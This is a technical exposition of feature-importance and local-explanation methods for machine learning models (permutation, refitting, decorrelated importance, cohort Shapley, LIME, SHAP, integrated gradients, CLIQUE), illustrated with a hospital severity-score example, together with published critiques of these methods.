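### Refitting and grouping

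Refitting also avoids impossible cases, as the bicycle example showed. Hooker and Mentch compared four remedies in their ten-variable simulation: conditional permutation, retraining without the variable, retraining after shuffling it, and retraining after replacing it with plausible values. All four ranked the variables in the same order, apart from random variation. The title of the published version, written with Zhou in 2021, states that variable importance "requires at least one more model". The extra model can be of the outcome without the variable, or of the variable given the others.

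Refitting, like conditional permutation, can miss a variable's importance when other variables contain the same information. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) shows that refitting scores fall as a variable's correlation with the others rises, while ordinary permutation scores depend on the variable's coefficient and are unaffected by the correlation. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) warns that two highly dependent variables can each have a high permutation score and a very low conditional one, because each contains the other's information.

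Removing the two correlated variables together solves this problem. Hooker and Mentch say that removing variables jointly and retraining the model is the most reliable check they know, and that no set of single-variable scores can replace it. With 12 variables there are 66 pairs to try, so it helps to decide on groups beforehand. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) notes that an algorithm can also form the groups, which is useful in genetics, where many variables are highly correlated. A group's score can't show which of its variables matter.

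### Decorrelated importance

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, regard the effect of correlation on refitting scores as a bias. They instead propose the refitting score a variable would have if it were independent of the others and the outcome still depended on the variables in the same way. In simulations with a correlation of 0.8, *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) found that ordinary refitting and Shapley values underestimated the importance of correlated variables, but the decorrelated score did not.

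Borgonovo and colleagues prove that for a perfect model under squared error, ordinary permutation importance is exactly twice the decorrelated score. Permutation would therefore measure something sensible if the model were right everywhere, including in regions without data. Decorrelated importance also depends on those regions, so the analyst must estimate how the outcome would behave there.

If a variable is perfectly correlated with others, its decorrelated importance score cannot be estimated. In *Feature Importance* (2023), Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that the score's confidence interval would then be infinitely wide, and they think it is reasonable to say that the variable's importance cannot be determined from the data. Refitting the model without the variable or computing Shapley values would still give a number, but correlation changes the quantity these methods estimate.

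*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* argues that a measure need not always ignore correlation. For example, a hospital deciding whether to pay for a second blood test has good reason to consider how closely the results correlate with those of the first.

### Comparing a case only with real cases

Mase and colleagues avoid synthetic cases altogether. Their method, cohort Shapley, explains one target case by comparing it with groups of real cases, or cohorts. The analyst decides for each variable which values count as similar to the target's. The value of a set S of variables is then

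v(S) = the average prediction among real cases similar to the target on every variable in S.

When S is empty, the cohort is the whole data set. Adding variables to S narrows the cohort towards the target. The Shapley rule takes each variable's effect on the cohort's mean and averages it over all the orders in which the variables can be added.

Mase and colleagues give an example of a model that has three variables, each 0 or 1, and predicts x₁ − 2x₂. All eight combinations are equally common, so the average prediction is −0.5. For a target whose values are all 0, the prediction is 0. Narrowing the cohort to cases with x₁ = 0 always lowers the mean prediction by 0.5, narrowing it to x₂ = 0 always raises the mean by 1, and narrowing it to x₃ = 0 makes no difference. The scores are therefore −0.5, 1 and 0, which add up to 0.5, the difference between the target's prediction and the average.

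Now suppose that the combination (1, 1, 0) cannot occur. The model is the same, but x₃ becomes correlated with the other variables, and its score rises from 0 to 0.03. Researchers disagree about whether a variable that the model does not use should get any credit.

Cohort Shapley needs only a list of cases and their predictions, which is why Mase and colleagues could apply it to the secret COMPAS model. It also needs a definition of "similar", which is difficult to choose for continuous variables. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that if "similar" means "equal" and every value in the data is unique, every variable gets the same score on average, whatever the model does. This is because whichever variable comes first narrows the cohort to the target alone and receives the whole score. Treating values within a wider band as similar avoids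 this, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the scores changed with the width of the band.

Exact calculation also takes exponentially longer as the number of variables grows. Hama and colleagues developed an approximation whose running time grows in proportion to the number of cases times the number of variables, and applied it to a chemistry problem with 1,024 variables.

### True to the model or true to the data

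The same dispute affects every method that fills in missing variables, including SAGE for global scores and SHAP for single predictions. If the analyst knows only the variables in S, there are two ways to average the model's predictions over the rest:

- marginal removal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X₋S)]
- conditional removal: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Marginal removal draws the missing values from the whole population, regardless of the known values, while conditional removal draws them only from cases that match the known values. The two methods are identical when the variables are independent.

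Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal removal. Their example has two variables that are always equal, each 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and a model that returns the first and ignores the second. When both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. Marginal removal attributes all 0.5 to the first variable, while conditional removal attributes 0.25 to each, because knowing the second reveals the first.

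Janzing and colleagues consider the conditional answer wrong because a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. To find out what an input does, an experimenter would change it and leave the others alone, even if the inputs always vary together in nature, and marginal removal does the same.

Sundararajan and Najmi describe a related fairness problem. A conditional score can suggest that a model uses a prohibited variable when it does not. They fitted a linear model to data on diabetes patients. The model gave seven of the ten variables a weight of zero, but conditional removal assigned importance to all seven.

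Mase and colleagues, by contrast, want to allow credit for unused variables, so that a score can reveal an indirect dependence on race. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, demonstrate the effect with health records of 25,535 people. They trained a model to predict death within five years without using body mass index. Body mass index still received credit under conditional removal, because it is correlated with variables that the model did use, such as waist circumference.

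Chen and colleagues hold that neither approach is right in general, and support this with two experiments. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default. For each borrower, they ranked the variables by importance and set them to their averages one after another, in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This shows that the marginal ranking describes the model better, but the other ranking could hardly have done better on this test. In a linear model, a variable's marginal Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average, and setting the variable to its average changes the prediction by exactly that amount.

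The second experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a model that tends to select one gene from each correlated group. Conditional scores identified more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they also assigned importance to genes that the model had not selected. Marginal scores reflected the correlations better when the model was fitted with a different method, which spreads weight over correlated genes. Researchers can therefore deal with correlation partly through their choice of model.

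Marginal removal is better for finding bugs, checking whether a model's formula uses a variable, or telling someone which input would change their prediction. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that marginal removal can show whether a model depends on weight or on body mass index, a distinction that conditional removal tends to blur. Marginal values are also much easier to estimate. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree models, use marginal removal by default. Readers of those scores should check whether the model had to extrapolate, for instance by looking for absurd predictions, such as a negative house price.

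Conditional removal is better for learning which variables carry information about an outcome, or whether predictions vary with a variable that the model doesn't use. It doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the variable in the world. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) finds undesirable effects in both approaches when variables are correlated, and considers using knowledge of cause and effect instead.

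### Two blood tests for one biomarker

Suppose the hospital introduces a second blood test for the same biomarker. The new test's results have a correlation of 0.99 with the old one's, and both are normally distributed. The model still uses only the old test, and the outcome depends on that test's value as before. The scores for the whole hospital are now as follows.

| Measure | Old test | New test |
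|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 6.4 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.13 | 0 |
| Refitting | 0.06 | 0 |
| Decorrelated refitting | 3.2 | 0 |
| Shapley, marginal removal | 1.92 | 0 |
| Shapley, conditional removal | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The refitting scores show that the hospital could stop doing the old test, because a retrained model could use the new one instead and its loss would barely rise. But removing both tests raises the loss by 3.2, as much as removing the old test did when it was the only one, so it would be a serious mistake to drop both because each has a low refitting score.

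Conditional Shapley values are the only scores in the table that show that the new test is informative. However, adding this near-copy of the biomarker also moves the unit ahead of the biomarker, although neither the patients nor the model has changed. Before the new test was added, the biomarker's share was 1.92 and the unit's was 1.6. Now the biomarker and the new test have a combined share of 1.5, and the unit's share is 2.02.

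If the new test were an exact copy of the old one, the formula could use its results instead without changing any predictions. The formula could also use 10 times the old result minus 6 times the new one and make the same predictions, but the old test's permutation score would then be 40. The hospital could not tell from past records which formula was right. It would need patients for whom the two tests disagree.

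## Explaining a single prediction

Global importance scores describe the hospital's patients as a group, but a doctor usually wants to know about one patient. For example, a patient in intensive care might have a standardised age of 1 and a standardised biomarker of 0.5. When only the original blood test is in use, the model gives her a score of 4 × 0.5 = 2.

Someone who asks why she scored 2 may want to know any of these:

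- What moved her score away from a typical one?
- What would change her score now?
- What made her score accurate?

An answer about accuracy is in units of loss, while the others are in points of the severity score. The answers can also conflict. For example, age can be credited with moving her score away from a typical one even though changing her age would not change her score.

### LIME: imitating the model near one case

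Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). A model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole, but a simple formula may still imitate it well near one case. LIME finds that formula in four steps:

1. Make several thousand altered versions of the case. For a text, delete words at random. For a table, draw new values for the variables.
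2. Run the opaque model on each altered version.
3. Give each version a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with few variables, to the weighted predictions, and report its coefficients.

In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g).

Here z is an altered version of the original case, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts of the original z keeps. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of words. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and the original, and σ, the kernel width, sets how far the neighbourhood extends.

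Each coefficient is in the units of the model's output, which for a classifier is usually a probability, so a word with a coefficient of 0.1 adds ten percentage points to the simple model's prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the prediction depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a pattern specific to this collection that would not help it classify text from other sources.

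According to its documentation, the standard LIME package divides each continuous variable in a table into quartiles by default. The simple model's inputs then record only whether a value falls in the same quartile as the case's value, so each coefficient is the difference in the simple model's prediction between being inside that quartile and being outside it. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, prove that when the opaque model is linear, these coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and that a variable the model never uses gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. Two patients whose values fall in the same quartiles get the same explanation, but a small change that moves a value across a quartile boundary can change the explanation completely.

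The altered cases come from the whole range of the data, so only the weights make the explanation local. If age and the biomarker follow normal distributions, the intensive-care patient's coefficients under the default settings are about 2.7 for age, 0.4 for the biomarker and −0.1 for the unit. Age has by far the largest coefficient because about three quarters of the total weight falls on altered cases labelled "ward". Narrowing the kernel width from the default of 1.3 to 0.5 lowers age to about 1.3 and raises the biomarker to about 1.1. The software also reports how much of the variance in the weighted predictions the simple model explains. At the default width this is only about 20%, a sign that the simple model imitates the opaque one poorly.

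### SHAP: dividing the distance from an average

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It uses the same Shapley rule as SAGE, but divides up one prediction instead of a reduction in loss:

prediction for the case = average prediction in the reference population + sum of the variables' SHAP values.

Here v(S) is the model's average prediction when the variables in S keep the case's values and the others take values from the reference population. Marginal and conditional removal give the same values in the hospital because its variables are independent.

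The table gives all eight values for the intensive-care patient, first with all patients as the reference population and then with intensive-care patients only.

| Variables kept at her values | v(S), all patients | v(S), intensive care only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Age | 1.6 | 0 |
| Biomarker | 0.4 | 2 |
| Unit | 0 | 0 |
| Age, biomarker | 2 | 2 |
| Age, unit | 0 | 0 |
| Biomarker, unit | 2 | 2 |
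| All three | 2 | 2 |

For example, if only her age is known, there is an 80% chance that the ward formula applies, which gives 2 × 1 = 2, and a 20% chance that the intensive-care formula applies, which averages 0. The value is therefore 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6.

Averaging over the six orders of arrival, with all patients as the reference population, gives these scores:

- Age adds 1.6 when it arrives before the unit and nothing when it arrives after. Each happens in half of the orders, so its SHAP value is 0.8.
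- The biomarker adds 0.4 before the unit and 2 after it, for an average of 1.2.
- The unit adds nothing if it arrives first or last. It lowers the value by 1.6 if only age has arrived and raises it by 1.6 if only the biomarker has. Its SHAP value is 0.

The three scores add up to 2, the difference between her score and the hospital average of 0.

The unit's SHAP value is zero because two large effects cancel. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes SHAP interaction values, which separate each variable's own effect from the effects it shares with others. For this patient, age contributes 1.6 on its own and the biomarker 0.4. The interaction between age and unit contributes −1.6, because being in intensive care makes her age irrelevant. The interaction between biomarker and unit contributes +1.6, because being in intensive care makes her biomarker count in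 full. Age's ordinary SHAP value includes half of its interaction with the unit, so it is 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8.

### Changing the reference population

When the patient is compared only with intensive-care patients, age scores 0, the biomarker 2 and the unit 0. The patient and the model are the same as before, and both comparison populations have an average score of 0. The result differs because every replacement patient now comes from intensive care, so the calculation never uses the ward formula.

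Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show that, under marginal removal, the SHAP values against a population are the average of the SHAP values against each of its members. This makes it possible to trace where age got its credit. Against ward patients only, age scores 1, the biomarker 1 and the unit 0. Four patients in five are on the ward, so the scores against everyone are

- age: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8
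- biomarker: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2.

All of age's credit comes from comparisons with ward patients. If half of the hospital's patients were in intensive care, this patient's age would score only 0.5. Amoukou and Brunel show that when a model switches between two linear formulas in this way, a variable in the formula not used for a case still gets credit, in proportion to how often that formula is used for other cases. They conclude that SHAP values are not purely local.

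Merrick and Taly give another example, a model that recommends hiring an applicant to a moving company only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. The model treats the two variables identically. Of the applicants, 90% are male and 50% are good lifters. With marginal removal and the actual applicants as the reference population, the SHAP values for a man who lifts well are 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting. If the reference population instead contains every combination of the two variables equally often, each variable gets 0.375. Being male gets little credit in the first calculation because nearly all the applicants are male. Someone who saw only those scores could easily underestimate how strictly the model excludes women.

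*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes SHAP values as explaining why the model made this prediction instead of the average one. It adds that the model may not predict the average for any possible case. The hiring model, for instance, returns only 0 or 1, but its average over the applicants is 0.5.

The reference population should therefore match the comparison the reader has in mind. A doctor who wonders why this patient scored higher than others in intensive care needs the scores of 0 and 2. Someone who knows only that she is in the hospital, and wants to know how her details lead from the hospital average to her score, needs 0.8 and 1.2.

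### Calculating SHAP values

With many variables, an analyst can estimate SHAP values from random orders of arrival, as SAGE does. Lundberg and Lee proposed another method, Kernel SHAP, which turns the problem into a regression much like LIME's:

1. Choose some sets of variables and calculate v(S) for each by averaging the model's predictions over reference cases.
2. Describe each set by a row of ones and zeros that records which variables it contains.
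3. Fit a linear model that predicts v(S) from these rows. With d variables, the weight of a set is (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)], where C(d, |S|) is the number of different sets of that size.

The coefficients are the SHAP values, and they are exact if the regression includes every set. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, so the fit must equal the average prediction for the empty set and the case's own prediction for the full set. It also gives more weight to very small and very large sets. With 12 variables, a set of one or eleven variables gets 252 times the weight of a set of six. LIME's weights depend on closeness to the case and do not produce Shapley values, so its coefficients need not add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.

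Tree models allow a much faster exact calculation, called Tree SHAP. To find v(S), the algorithm sends the case down each tree. At a split on a variable in S, it follows the branch that matches the case. At a split on any other variable, it follows both branches and weights the results by the number of training cases that went each way. If a tree for the hospital splits on the unit first, the prediction for a patient whose unit is unknown is 80% of the ward branch's prediction plus 20% of the other branch's.

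Doing this separately for each set would still take too long. Lundberg and colleagues instead go through each tree once, tracking what share of the sets of each size reaches each leaf. The work per leaf then grows with the square of the tree's depth, not with the number of sets. For one of their models, which predicts death from 79 variables with trees at most four splits deep, the factor falls from 79 × 2⁷⁹ to 16. For a model of kidney disease with 333 variables, they estimate that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to get reasonably stable scores for their data set.

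An older shortcut follows the case's path through the tree and credits each variable with the change in the average prediction at the splits on that variable. This amounts to adding the variables in a single order, the order in which the tree splits on them. Lundberg and colleagues show that, with this method, a variable's credit can fall when the model is changed to depend on it more.

The SHAP package documentation describes two versions of the tree calculation. If the analyst supplies a background data set, the software defaults to marginal removal with those cases as the reference population, and 100 to 1,000 random cases are enough. Otherwise, it uses the number of training cases that went down each branch. Two analysts who both accept the default can therefore get different scores for the same patient if only one supplies background data.

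They may also get scores in different units. For a regression model such as the hospital's, SHAP values are in the same units as the prediction. For a yes-or-no outcome, a random forest from the scikit-learn library gives scores in probability, while XGBoost, another program for tree models, gives them in log-odds by default. A SHAP value of 0.69 in log-odds doubles the odds, which raises a probability of 50% to 67% but a probability of 1% only to about 2%. An analyst can ask the software for probabilities instead, but this requires a background data set.

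### Integrated gradients

In a neural network, software can calculate the gradient, the rate at which the prediction changes with each variable at the case's own values. In the hospital's formula for intensive care, the gradient is 4 points per standard deviation for the biomarker and 0 for age. The unit has no gradient because it is a category.

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes in a variable. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one variable, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the variable goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. When the variable is 2, the gradient is zero, even though the variable alone accounts for the output being 1 rather than 0.

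Their method, integrated gradients, compares the case x with a chosen baseline x′. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the case, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled in each variable:

score of variable j = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα,

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, the distance is 2, and the score is 1.

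The scores are in the units of the output and add up to the prediction for the case minus the prediction for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps along the line were usually enough to come within 5%, and recommended checking the sum and adding steps if it doesn't match that difference. For the intensive-care patient, with an average intensive-care patient as the baseline, the scores are 0 for age and 4 × 0.5 = 2 for the biomarker, the same as the SHAP scores when the comparison group is intensive-care patients.

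The two methods can disagree. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the case is (1, 3). On the straight line from the baseline to the case, the first number is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley rule raises the numbers one at a time and averages over both orders. Raising either number alone leaves the minimum at 0, so whichever is raised second gets the credit, and each averages 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

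The baseline serves as the reference population. For images it is often a black picture, and for text it can be a set of all-zero word vectors. Sundararajan and colleagues used the all-zero baseline with a network that classified questions by the type of answer they called for. The network correctly treated the words "how many" as a sign of a numeric answer, but it also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms in a molecule got identical scores despite being bonded to different atoms, which revealed that the network did not fully combine information about atoms with information about their neighbours.

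### What would change the score now

An analyst can study this question directly by changing the patient's values and running the model again. Raising her biomarker from 0.5 to 0.75 raises her score from 2 to 3. Changing her age alone leaves the score at 2. Changing her unit alone also leaves it at 2, but only because the ward formula happens to give 2 × 1 = 2. Changing both can change the score, since a ward patient with an age of 0.25 would score 0.5.

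SHAP values do not show how much a patient's score would change if one feature changed. Age has a SHAP value of 0.8 when this patient is compared with all patients, but no change in age alone would lower the patient's score. The biomarker has a SHAP value of 1.2, but setting it to its average would lower the score by 2.

Suppose the hospital sends an alert for any score above 1.5. This patient would not have triggered one if her biomarker had been below 0.375, or if she had been on the ward and her age had been below 0.75. Hama and colleagues point out that many such changes, to one variable or several, might reverse a prediction. An analyst who reports only one should say why it is relevant, for instance because it is the smallest or the only one the person could make.

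### What made the score accurate

To find out whether a variable made a prediction more accurate, an analyst needs the actual outcome. Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, propose a method for this called CLIQUE, which resembles permutation importance for one case:

1. Predict the case with a model trained on data that did not include it, and record the loss.
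2. Replace one variable's value with each of about 25 values that span its distribution, and leave the other variables alone.
3. Subtract the original loss from the average loss over these replacements.

As a formula, the importance of variable j for case i is

Vᵢⱼ = (1/M) Σₘ L(f(x̃ᵢ(j, m)), yᵢ) − L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where x̃ᵢ(j, m) is the case with the m-th replacement value, M is the number of replacements and yᵢ is the actual outcome. Bladen and colleagues use absolute error as the loss. A positive score means that the variable's real value made the prediction more accurate than the replacements did, and a negative score means the opposite.

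Suppose the hospital later records an outcome of 2 for the intensive-care patient. Age scores 0, because replacing it changes nothing. The unit also scores 0, because both formulas give 2. If the biomarker follows a normal distribution, it scores about 3.6, meaning that a typical replacement would have put the prediction about 3.6 points off. If the recorded outcome had been 3, the biomarker would have scored about 3.0. Its SHAP value would be the same in both cases, because SHAP values for a prediction don't depend on the outcome.

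Bladen and colleagues tested CLIQUE on simulated data in which the outcome is 1 only if two variables are both above −1/3. When one is below that level, changing the other makes no difference. In such cases, the average size of the other variable's score was 0.009 for CLIQUE, 0.232 for SHAP and 0.411 for LIME, after scaling each method's largest score to 1. LIME did better with a much narrower kernel. They caution that this is not a general ranking of the methods, because it tests only whether a variable scores zero when changing it would do nothing. When both variables are low, each helps explain why the outcome is below average, so a nonzero SHAP value is reasonable if the goal is to explain that difference from the average.

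The methods also gave different results on real cases. In data on the strength of 1,030 concrete samples, cement and age were the most important variables overall. For one sample, CLIQUE ranked water clearly first, while SHAP, LIME and a third method still emphasised age or cement.

SHAP can also explain a model's accuracy if the analyst applies it to the loss on each case instead of the prediction. Lundberg and colleagues did this with a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take, using 2,185 variables and 147,000 procedures. They trained it on one year of records and simulated its use over the next three. Partway through, they deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The error was not visible in the model's overall loss, but the loss credited to one of the rooms changed abruptly at that point. The same check uncovered an unnoticed, temporary problem with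 the electronic records that affected the variable for general anaesthesia. It also showed that a variable for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, lowered the loss at first but raised it by the end, because technology and staffing had changed how long the treatment took.

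## Judging whether a local explanation can be trusted

When the reference population is the whole hospital, SHAP gives the intensive-care patient's age a score of 0.8, although changing her age alone would never change her severity score. Several researchers consider results like this a fault in the method. Whether they are right depends on what a local score is supposed to measure, and even SHAP's critics disagree about that.

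### Credit from a formula that does not apply

Amoukou and Brunel hold that a local explanation should give no importance to a variable that doesn't influence the prediction and isn't statistically linked to one that does. They prove that exact SHAP values can break this rule even when all variables are independent, so neither correlation nor sampling error causes the violation.

Their theorem covers piecewise linear models, which divide the cases into regions and apply a separate linear formula in each. A range of values for each variable defines a region, as in a decision tree. The hospital's model has two regions, the ward and intensive care. The theorem splits a variable's SHAP value into one part per region, and each part has two sources:

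- Membership. Knowing the variable's value can make it more or less likely that the case belongs to the region.
- The region's formula. This is the variable's coefficient in the formula, times the distance between the case's value and the region's average, times a weight. The weight is the probability that a case with the values known so far belongs to the region, averaged over all orders of arrival.

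Only the ward formula contributes to the score for the patient's age. Its coefficient for age is 2, and her age is 1 above the average. The weight is 0.4 because age is added before the unit in half of the orders, and in those orders the ward formula has an 80% chance of applying. The score is 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.8.

Age gets this credit because the method averages over the orders in which variables can be added, and in half of them age is added while the person's unit is still unknown. More data or computing power would not remove the credit. It shrinks when several variables can each rule out the other formula. With three such variables, age would get credit only in the quarter of orders that place it before all three. Regional methods such as R-LOCO try to avoid the problem by averaging only over similar cases.

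Many neural networks are also piecewise linear, and Amoukou and Brunel expect the same difficulty with them. But the boundaries between a network's regions usually depend on several variables at once, so the theorem does not strictly cover these networks.

Amoukou and Brunel also ran a simulation with six independent variables, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The model returns X₁ + X₂ when X₆ is negative and X₃ + X₄ when it is positive. Excluding X₆, they measured the share of the active formula's two variables that each method ranked in its top two. They report 41% for SHAP and 53% for LIME.

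The figure for SHAP is hard to reconcile with the theorem, which implies that a variable's score is 0.75 times its value if it is in the active formula and 0.25 times if it is in the other formula. Ranking variables by the size of their scores would then find about 80% of those in the active formula. The theorem is better evidence than the simulation. In this example, SHAP gives some credit to the other formula but usually gives more to the active one.

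### A decisive variable that scores zero

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes small models in which SHAP seems to rank the variables backwards. The smallest has two variables, each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common.

| x₁ | x₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

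For a case in which both variables are 1, the average prediction is 0.75 if neither variable is known, 1 if only x₁ is known, 1.25 if only x₂ is known, and 1 if both are known.

- If x₁ arrives first, it adds 0.25 and x₂ then adds nothing.
- If x₂ arrives first, it adds 0.5 and x₁ then subtracts 0.25.

The SHAP value is 0 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂. But x₁ = 1 guarantees a prediction of 1, so changing x₂ alone would not affect the prediction.

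Létoffé and colleagues use a logical test of relevance. They look for sets of variables whose values guarantee the prediction, and keep only the sets from which no variable can be dropped without losing that guarantee. A variable is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets. In the example, the only such set contains just x₁, so x₁ is relevant and the other variable is not. SHAP nevertheless assigns x₁ an importance of zero and attributes all the importance to the irrelevant variable.

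The problem extends beyond yes-or-no variables. Létoffé and colleagues build a continuous model, in which small changes to a case can have only small effects on the prediction, and it has the same fault. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that for every even number of variables from four upwards, there is a model that gives a relevant variable a score of zero and an irrelevant one a nonzero score. These proofs show that such models exist, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

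In an earlier paper, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), the same three researchers blame the value function v(S) and defend the Shapley rule. Their replacement sets v(S) to 1 if the variables in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. With this function, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0 in the two-variable example.

For the intensive-care patient, the replacement assigns 2/3 to the biomarker and 1/6 each to age and unit. Age gets credit because both of the hospital's formulas happen to give her a score of 2, so her age and biomarker determine her score whatever her unit. If her biomarker were 0.6 instead of 0.5, her age would be irrelevant. Amoukou and Brunel would call age irrelevant in both cases because the intensive-care formula does not contain it.

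Létoffé and colleagues also compared the rankings from SHAP and from their replacement on real data, using an overlap score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top few variables. The average overlap ranged from below 0.1 to 0.84 on ten tabular data sets and was zero on images of handwritten digits. The two definitions clearly differ in practice, but this is a weakness of SHAP only for someone who wants to know what guarantees a prediction.

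### What can be said for the scores

SHAP's score of 0.25 for x₂ is correct, but it answers a different question. Learning only that x₂ is 1 raises the expected prediction from 0.75 to 1.25. The example also satisfies Shapley's axioms. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero only for a variable that adds nothing to any set, and x₂ adds 0.5 to the empty set. The hospital patient's age is not a dummy either, because the ward formula uses it. In Amoukou and Brunel's theorem, a variable that appears in no formula and defines no region still scores zero.

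A score relative to a population also isn't meant to describe the effect of a small change. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts x₁ − x₂² for a person with x₂ = 4. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, the average of x₂² is 13 and the SHAP value of x₂ is 13 − 16 = −3. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the SHAP value is +12. In both cases, the slope of the prediction with respect to x₂ is −8 at this person's value. The sign of the SHAP value shows whether x₂ raises or lowers the prediction relative to the population average, so the person can't use it to decide which way to change x₂.

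This defence works less well for x₁'s value of zero. Even as a comparison with the population, that zero is the sum of two effects, +0.25 and −0.25, which cancel. SHAP interaction values would show that x₁ contributes 0.25 on its own, x₂ contributes 0.5 on its own, and their interaction contributes −0.5, half of which is assigned to x₁. Analysts should check these values before dismissing a variable because its SHAP value is near zero.

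Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite researchers who drew that conclusion in a study of cancer trials, taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' overall survival.

### When a score is no better than a guess

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a variable's score can tell a user how the model behaves near a case. For example, the user may want to know whether the prediction would rise or fall if the variable increased a little, or whether it would change at all. Their main theorem has three conditions:

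- The method is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction in the reference population. Linear means that if the model adds up a separate function of each variable, each variable gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements.
- The variable can take any value in a range around the case, and the reference population includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
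- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either of the behaviours in question near the case with piecewise linear behaviour farther away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Linear models do not, and for them the scores do reveal how the model behaves.

Suppose the user sees only the score and has to decide whether the prediction is rising or falling. Specificity is the probability of answering "rising" when that is true, and sensitivity is the probability of answering "falling" when that is true. Each is calculated for the model on which the user does worst. The theorem states that

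specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who ignored the score and tossed a coin would have 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

If a model has a single variable and predicts 0 for the case, completeness makes the variable's score 0 minus the average prediction. One such model could rise near the case while another falls. Their predictions far from the case can be anything, so both models could have an average prediction of −1. The variable would then score 1 in both models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any behaviour near the case is compatible with any score.

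This result describes the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable for a trained model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied a very simple family of curves with one random coefficient. Even for these curves, under the conditions they set, the sign of the score disagreed with the direction of the curve at least a quarter of the time.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. For 20 test cases per data set, they moved one variable at a time by up to 10% of its range. They recorded whether the prediction was higher on average when the variable went up than when it went down, and whether the prediction varied unusually much. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these results little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data. Their version of LIME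 sampled altered cases from around the case being explained, while the standard package samples from the whole range of the data. On images, every method performed close to guessing.

These results are strong evidence against using SHAP or integrated gradients to advise someone on what to change. They do not affect the claim that the patient's biomarker accounts for 1.2 points of the difference between her score and the hospital average, because that claim is not about how the model behaves near her values.

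### Asking the model directly

An analyst with access to the model can skip the scores and test what would change a prediction by running the model on altered cases, as in the hospital example. In the two-variable example, setting x₁ to 0 changes the prediction from 1 to 1.5, and setting x₂ to 0 leaves it at 1.

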